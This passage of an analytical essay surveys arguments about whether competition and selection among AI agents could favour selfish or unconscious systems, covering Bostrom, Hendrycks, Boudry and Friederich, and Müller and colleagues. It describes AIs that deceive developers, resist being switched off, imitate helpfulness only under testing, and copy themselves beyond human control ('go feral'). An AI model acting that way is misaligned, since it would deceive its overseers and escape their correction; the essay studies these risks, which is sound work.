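Bostrom considers two ways to protect eudaemonic agents if competition does threaten them. One is to prevent their rivals from appearing. Careful checking could prevent random copying errors, but new combinations of modules could still have unforeseen effects, and minds change as they learn. Some people alive today would willingly give up leisure to multiply faster. Preventing every dangerous variant might require stopping society from changing, which Bostrom considers undesirable in itself.

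He prefers to change what competition rewards by taxing outsourcing and subsidising eudaemonic minds. In the earlier example, eudaemonic agents grew by 2% a year and their rivals by 5%. If the two groups are equally rich, shifting 1.5 percentage points of growth from the rivals to the eudaemonic agents lets both grow by 3.5%, so their shares stop changing. The tax is less wasteful than a ban because outsourcing continues where it is most useful.

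People who value eudaemonic lives could pay for them voluntarily, but Bostrom doubts this would be enough. Powerful rivals might steal from these people, and their own values might change over time. Free-riding is another problem. If a million people want such lives to exist in the distant future, each can see that one contribution makes almost no difference, so each may spend the money on something else.

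If only one country adopts the tax, it will fall behind countries that don't. Suppose its neighbour starts out equally rich, has no eudaemonic agents and grows by 5% a year. After a century, the country with the tax has 19% of their combined wealth instead of half. Protecting fewer agents would slow its growth less. If eudaemonic agents held only a tenth of the country's wealth, it could keep their share constant and still grow by 4.7% a year, leaving it with 43% of the combined wealth after a century. But it would still be falling behind, and a country that expected this might abandon the policy early.

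Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could control evolution in the long run. It could be a democratic world government, a stable alliance, a superintelligent machine, a dictatorship or even a moral code that everyone upheld. A singleton would have no outside competitors, so it could put other things before growth without being outcompeted. It could also leave most of life alone.

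He allows that eudaemonic agents might survive without a singleton at first. In a war over resources, some of them could join the winning side, and if minds could bind themselves permanently to an alliance, the winners would have to keep protecting them. But such an alliance would be a kind of singleton, and the war would be a wasteful and dangerous way to create it.

Bostrom himself raises the most serious objection, that an oppressive singleton could be global and permanent. Carlsmith adds that people who call for control tend to imagine their favourite version of it, which may not be the one they get. Even a well-meaning authority could suppress the experiments by which people discover better ways to live. Carlsmith still thinks the best futures would need considerable limits on competition, at least from agents like his locusts.

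A singleton might also fail. Sotala expects every attempt to fail, though he doesn't explain why. Carlsmith notes that an authority would have to foresee conflicts within itself and changes in its own values, and also deal with selection among firms, cultures and programs. To catch every violation, it might have to inspect almost any piece of software. It may not need to catch them all, since laws against drunk driving do a lot of good without eliminating the offence. Countries have cooperated well to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but much less well on carbon emissions.

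The uncertainty about consciousness makes the tax hard to apply. A functionalist would probably subsidise a faithful upload of a human brain, while Tononi and Koch would regard it as an unconscious simulation that needs no protection. Agents would also have an incentive to seem conscious, and the authority might favour whichever ones did so most convincingly. It would be easier to protect the pastimes that disappear in the second scenario, because an authority can observe whether agents make music or spend time with friends, even though it can't observe whether they enjoy it.

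## Whether artificial agents face the selection the argument needs

Bostrom's scenarios assume that competition will change artificial agents much as natural selection changes animals. Selection doesn't require genes or bodies, so it could act on software. But people have more control over AI systems than over wild animals, because they build the systems, decide which ones to copy and can retrain those that misbehave.

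### The conditions for natural selection

The biologist Richard Lewontin stated three conditions for evolution by natural selection. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all of them.

- **Variation.** Individuals differ. AI agents can differ in their goals, their knowledge and how well they plan.
- **Inheritance.** Later individuals resemble earlier ones. Developers can copy a model exactly, modify it, or reuse its design and training data.
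- **Differences in reproduction that depend on the trait.** Some variants spread more than others because of how they differ, as when customers prefer a more accurate model.

Hendrycks also cites the Price equation, which describes how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. It has two parts:

total change = change from selection + change during transmission.

Suppose a company runs 100 AI agents, half of which flatter their users. Users like this, so the company replaces each flatterer with three copies and each of the others with one. There are now 150 flatterers and 50 others, so selection has raised the flatterers' share from 50% to 75%. If developers then retrain half of the 150 flatterers to be frank, the share falls to 37.5%, which is lower than it was at the start even though selection favoured flattery.

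The speed of evolution depends on what counts as a generation. In the calculation at the start, feelers with a 1% disadvantage took 500 generations to fall from half the population to less than 1%. If a generation is a new commercial model, and four come out each year, that fall would take 125 years. Hendrycks expects that some AIs, once released, will change thousands of times an hour. If each change counted as a generation, 500 generations would take less than half an hour.

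AI systems vary in traits such as flattery and running costs, but nobody knows whether they vary in consciousness. Competition among AIs could remove consciousness only if some were conscious and others were not, and if that difference passed to their successors and affected how widely they spread. If no AI is conscious, there is no consciousness among them to remove, though they could still displace people. If every capable AI is conscious, there are no unconscious variants for selection to favour.

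### Why Hendrycks expects selfish AI

Hendrycks calls an AI selfish if it behaves in ways that spread its own information at the expense of humans, whether or not it intends to. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, similarly acts without malice when it makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat them both.

He argues that companies and armies will adopt whichever agents help them beat their rivals. Agents that deceive people, gather resources or resist being switched off will often have an advantage, so they will spread. A company might have two equally useful AIs, one that it can switch off in a minute and one tied so closely into its operations that switching it off would halt the business. The second will probably last longer, even if nobody designed it to.

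Armies face even more pressure. Hendrycks imagines commanders who are certain to lose a war unless they give their weapons more autonomy, with a 10% chance of losing control of them. The commanders might accept that risk even though it could lead to human extinction.

Hendrycks doubts that the processes that made animals care for each other would protect people from AI. AIs share no recent ancestry with us and resemble each other much more closely, so kin selection would favour helping other AIs. Exchanging favours would protect us only while we had something to offer. In the earlier example, where an agent gained five times as much from receiving help as it lost by giving it, cooperation was worthwhile if the chance of meeting again was above 20%. If an AI gained only 1.05 times as much from a person's help as it lost by returning it, the chance would have to be above 95%. If it gained less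 than it lost, cooperation would not be worthwhile however often they met.

He also doesn't expect greater intelligence to solve the problem. It would do so only if moral truths were discoverable by reason and good for humans, and AIs acted on them.

These arguments are about altruism, not consciousness. Either a selfish AI or a helpful one might have intense experiences or none at all. Hendrycks considers an AI that replaces people with digital minds because those minds would produce more pleasure from the same space and energy. That would be a catastrophe for humanity, but the world would still contain a great deal of conscious experience.

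He comes closest to discussing consciousness when he considers AIs that can edit their own values. He expects AIs that value beauty, pleasure or friendship to lose to those that value only their own spread. The winners would resemble Gómez-Emilsson's pure replicators, which might or might not feel anything.

### The comparison with domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they don't think we can infer much about the result from this. They draw on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who argues that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In the clearest cases, variation is undirected, changes are small, and offspring inherit their traits from one or two parents. AI companies, by contrast, borrow ideas from each other and sometimes redesign whole systems at once.

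Boudry and Friederich consider foresight the most important difference. Developers choose designs based on how they expect those designs to behave. The more such choices direct evolution, the less Darwinian it is, and the less reason there is to expect the selfishness found in wild animals.

They think domestication is a better model. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. Dog breeders have often killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding, and many breeds are now gentle and obedient. Dog breeding meets Lewontin's conditions just as well as evolution in wolves does. Similarly, people at OpenAI decided what to build after GPT-4. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other programs and copying itself.

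Boudry and Friederich point out that domesticated agents can still be dangerous. How dangerous they are depends on what the people in control want. Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill.

Boudry and Friederich also deny that competition must make technology more dangerous. Flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed serious failures in Pan Am's security, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. They accept that AI may be harder to regulate, because it has so many uses and even its developers don't fully understand how it works.

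The example of flying applies best to AI where failures are obvious and harm the customer. Passengers can learn about a crash and choose another airline. If an AI system lost the capacity for experience but worked as well as before, customers would have no reason to complain.

Domesticating AI systems offers more protection against selfishness than against the loss of consciousness. Breeders can eliminate a trait they value while selecting for something else. Commercial tomatoes lost much of their flavour as breeders selected for yield and for fruit that travelled well. People noticed because they could taste the difference, but we have no comparable way to check whether an AI system is conscious.

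### Breeders who get traits they don't want

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two biologists and an AI researcher, criticise Boudry and Friederich in *Evolvable AI*. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the goals and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and human control weakens. In ecosystem scenarios, they say, even very simple programs evolve to cheat, exploit and deceive each other.

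In the Tierra experiment, small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasitic programs evolved, followed by programs that exploited the parasites. The experiment ran in a closed environment, but nobody had chosen to favour parasites.

Some current methods fall between the two. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, AI agents rewrite their own code to produce new versions. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, classes this system as domesticated because people chose the coding tests that largely determine which versions reproduce.

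Müller and colleagues object that in practice no single party controls the breeding. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can copy and change it. A developer might select for obedience, but a platform might then favour whatever keeps users online, and competition might reward companies for releasing a product early rather than making it safe.

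Suppose a developer makes 1.2 copies of an obedient assistant for every copy of a manipulative one. A platform then multiplies the manipulative one 1.5 times as fast because it is more engaging. Over both stages, the manipulative assistant spreads 1.25 times as fast as the obedient one. If it begins as 10% of the population, it makes up just over half after ten rounds, even though the developer selected against it in every round. The developer could retrain its own copies, but not those on other people's computers.

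Boudry replies that this is still breeding, only with many breeders, as with medieval crops. He attributes any harm to people's motives, as when tobacco companies made cigarettes more addictive. He may be right that this isn't blind evolution, but manipulation spreads in the example either way, which is just as worrying for anyone who wants to know which traits will spread. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes a similar result of competition as "survival of the most addictive".

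Boudry also argues that greater intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. Chess programs became far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. This is good evidence that a system can become more skilled without seeking to dominate, but a chess program has much less opportunity to escape control than an agent that can write software and use the internet.

Such an agent could "go feral", that is, reproduce without human control. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which they did so by exploiting weaknesses in computers. They acknowledge that this isn't yet evolution. The copies would also have to vary, pass on their differences and compete over many generations.

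Both sides agree that feral AI would be dangerous, and Boudry thinks some will probably escape eventually. Attempts to delete it could make it more resistant, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. He expects a long struggle like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. Müller and colleagues want strict controls on replication before anything escapes. Rana and Singh (2026) add in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators would need measurable thresholds to know when to apply such controls.

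Feral AI would come closest to the selection that the argument about consciousness needs. Nobody would preserve traits for their own sake, so experience and concern for people would each last only if it helped the programs spread or came with another trait that did.

Competition might also bring people and AI together instead of setting them against each other. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) describes research on whether the two could become a single evolutionary individual, as separate microbes once joined to form complex cells. Selection would then act on the combination, and human consciousness could survive, at least while the human part remained useful.

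### Selection for seeming to feel

Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that "man can act only on external and visible characters", whereas nature can act on every internal organ. This limit hardly matters for their purposes, since a dog that never bites is safe to live with whatever it feels, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to preserve consciousness or empathy. Buyers and regulators mostly judge AI systems by what they do, so they can select for these traits only through their effects on behaviour.

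Hendrycks points out that merely appearing useful can help a product spread. Seeming to have feelings could likewise help an AI spread, even if it had none. He describes Xiaoice, a Chinese service that offers a digital girlfriend to single men. Its users have reason to prefer a companion that seems affectionate, and he expects people who depend on AI companions to resist switching them off.

Testing can remove AI systems that poorly imitate a disposition to help people. Suppose half of all systems have a lasting disposition to help, even when nobody is watching. Another 49% are crude imitations and 1% are good ones. Each round of tests eliminates 60% of the crude imitations and 1% of everything else. After five rounds, crude imitations make up about 1% of the remaining systems, good imitations about 2%, and systems that really are disposed to help 97%.

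The tests have worked very well, but they can't distinguish the good imitations from genuine cases. If the good imitations need fewer resources to run and therefore spread 5% faster in each of the next 100 rounds, they end up as about 72% of the population.

Imitating helpfulness might not take less computation than being helpful, because an imitator has to work out when someone is watching. If being helpful is the easiest way to seem helpful, selection for systems that seem helpful will also favour systems that are.

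Selection can also act on a hidden lack of concern when that lack eventually affects behaviour. Hendrycks gives the example of Volkswagen, which fitted cars with software that reduced emissions during official tests but not on the road. An AI that behaved well only in tests could likewise be found out by its behaviour elsewhere.

If an unconscious system behaved exactly like a conscious one in every situation, no test of behaviour could reveal that it lacked experience. Researchers could inspect its internal workings, but they would need a correct theory of consciousness to know what to look for. A system's statements about itself are weak evidence, because developers can train it to claim or deny feelings, depending on what customers like.

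Müller and colleagues argue that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their "phenotype", or outward behaviour, and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that breeders worked this way for thousands of years without understanding genetics. That is true, but breeders sometimes got bad results. His joint paper with Friederich mentions potato varieties that turned out to be poisonous.

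Boudry also warns against taking alarming behaviour at face value. A language model that writes deceptive text may only be continuing a story as its training makes likely, just as one that declares its love need not be in love. He argues that a model's chances of being copied don't depend on whether it deceives anyone. This claim is too strong if developers decide which models to keep partly by how honest they seem, because a model that successfully deceived them would then be more likely to be kept.

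Boudry himself says that developers select in this way. He writes that when a model seems deceptive, AI companies retrain it and select against the behaviour in later releases. He also cites a post by Will Rinehart, who argues that the pressure to release new models has given companies strong incentives to build better tools for alignment (getting models to behave as their developers intend). Rinehart says that models have scored better on alignment tests over time.

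This is human-directed selection, and if Rinehart is right, competition can strengthen it, which supports Boudry and Friederich. But alignment tests measure behaviour, so two models that behaved alike would get the same score even if only one of them felt anything.

### Whether anyone will choose the outcome

Even if people choose every AI system carefully, the result may be a world they did not choose. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen.

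Farming is his main historical example. It produced more food from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming or die. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers. Nobody chose for farming to take over, even if individual farmers chose their seeds with great foresight.

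This is a problem for anyone who finds domestication reassuring. Boudry and Friederich are right that intelligent selection differs from blind selection, and they accept that market competition can have results nobody intended. But they focus on whether competition would make AI selfish. Assadi's example shows that competition can also change a whole way of life, even when each person involved acts sensibly.

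Societies don't always adopt the most competitive policies. Assadi notes that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and looser rules could make those countries more competitive. He suspects that the freedom to make such choices may be temporary. People today are rich enough to afford inefficient choices, and technology changes too quickly for selection to settle on the most competitive institutions. If growth and invention eventually slow, both protections against selection could disappear.

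He identifies three conditions, any of which could in principle prevent an evolutionary future:

- **A world government** could ban practices that give an advantage but that people don't want. Bostrom's singleton is a broader version of this idea.
- **Strong coordination** would let separate states agree to avoid such practices. They would need to trust each other's information and promises, which future technology such as reliable lie detection might make easier.
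- **A strong advantage for defence** would let a community ignore its competitors, because they couldn't conquer it even if they became much richer.

Bostrom doubts that a small minority could protect its property from richer neighbours. Whether it could depends partly on how many resources defence takes compared with attack. In the earlier example, a country that protected eudaemonic agents grew by 3.5% a year while its neighbour grew by 5%. If attack requires ten times as many resources as defence, the country is safe until its neighbour is ten times as rich, which takes about 160 years. If the gap keeps growing, a fixed advantage only delays conquest. For the country to stay safe permanently, defence's advantage would have to keep increasing, or its neighbour's growth would have to slow down.

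Assadi suggests that a society could preserve its values indefinitely by having advanced AI systems make important decisions and enforce laws. The systems needn't age or die, they could correct copying errors, and people might be able to reset them if their goals drifted. In Lewontin's terms, this would stop evolution by removing variation. It would also preserve any mistakes in the original goals.

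Assadi's conditions also give a way to estimate the risk. Suppose someone gives a world government a 40% chance, strong coordination a 50% chance if there is no world government, and strong defence a 30% chance if there is neither. The chance of having none of them is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7, or 21%. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of them, its probability is at least 21%. It could be higher, because a world government might still fail to control competition. Someone equally confident at each stage would have to be more than 78% sure of each condition to get the minimum below 1%.

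These are estimates of a future that nobody chose, which would not necessarily be bad. Assadi treats the loss of consciousness as an extreme case that could happen if experience turned out not to help in economic competition. Someone who gave that loss a 10% chance in an evolutionary future would multiply 21% by 10% to get about 2%. This figure leaves out the possibility that people would deliberately choose a future of unconscious successors, mistakenly believing that those successors could feel.
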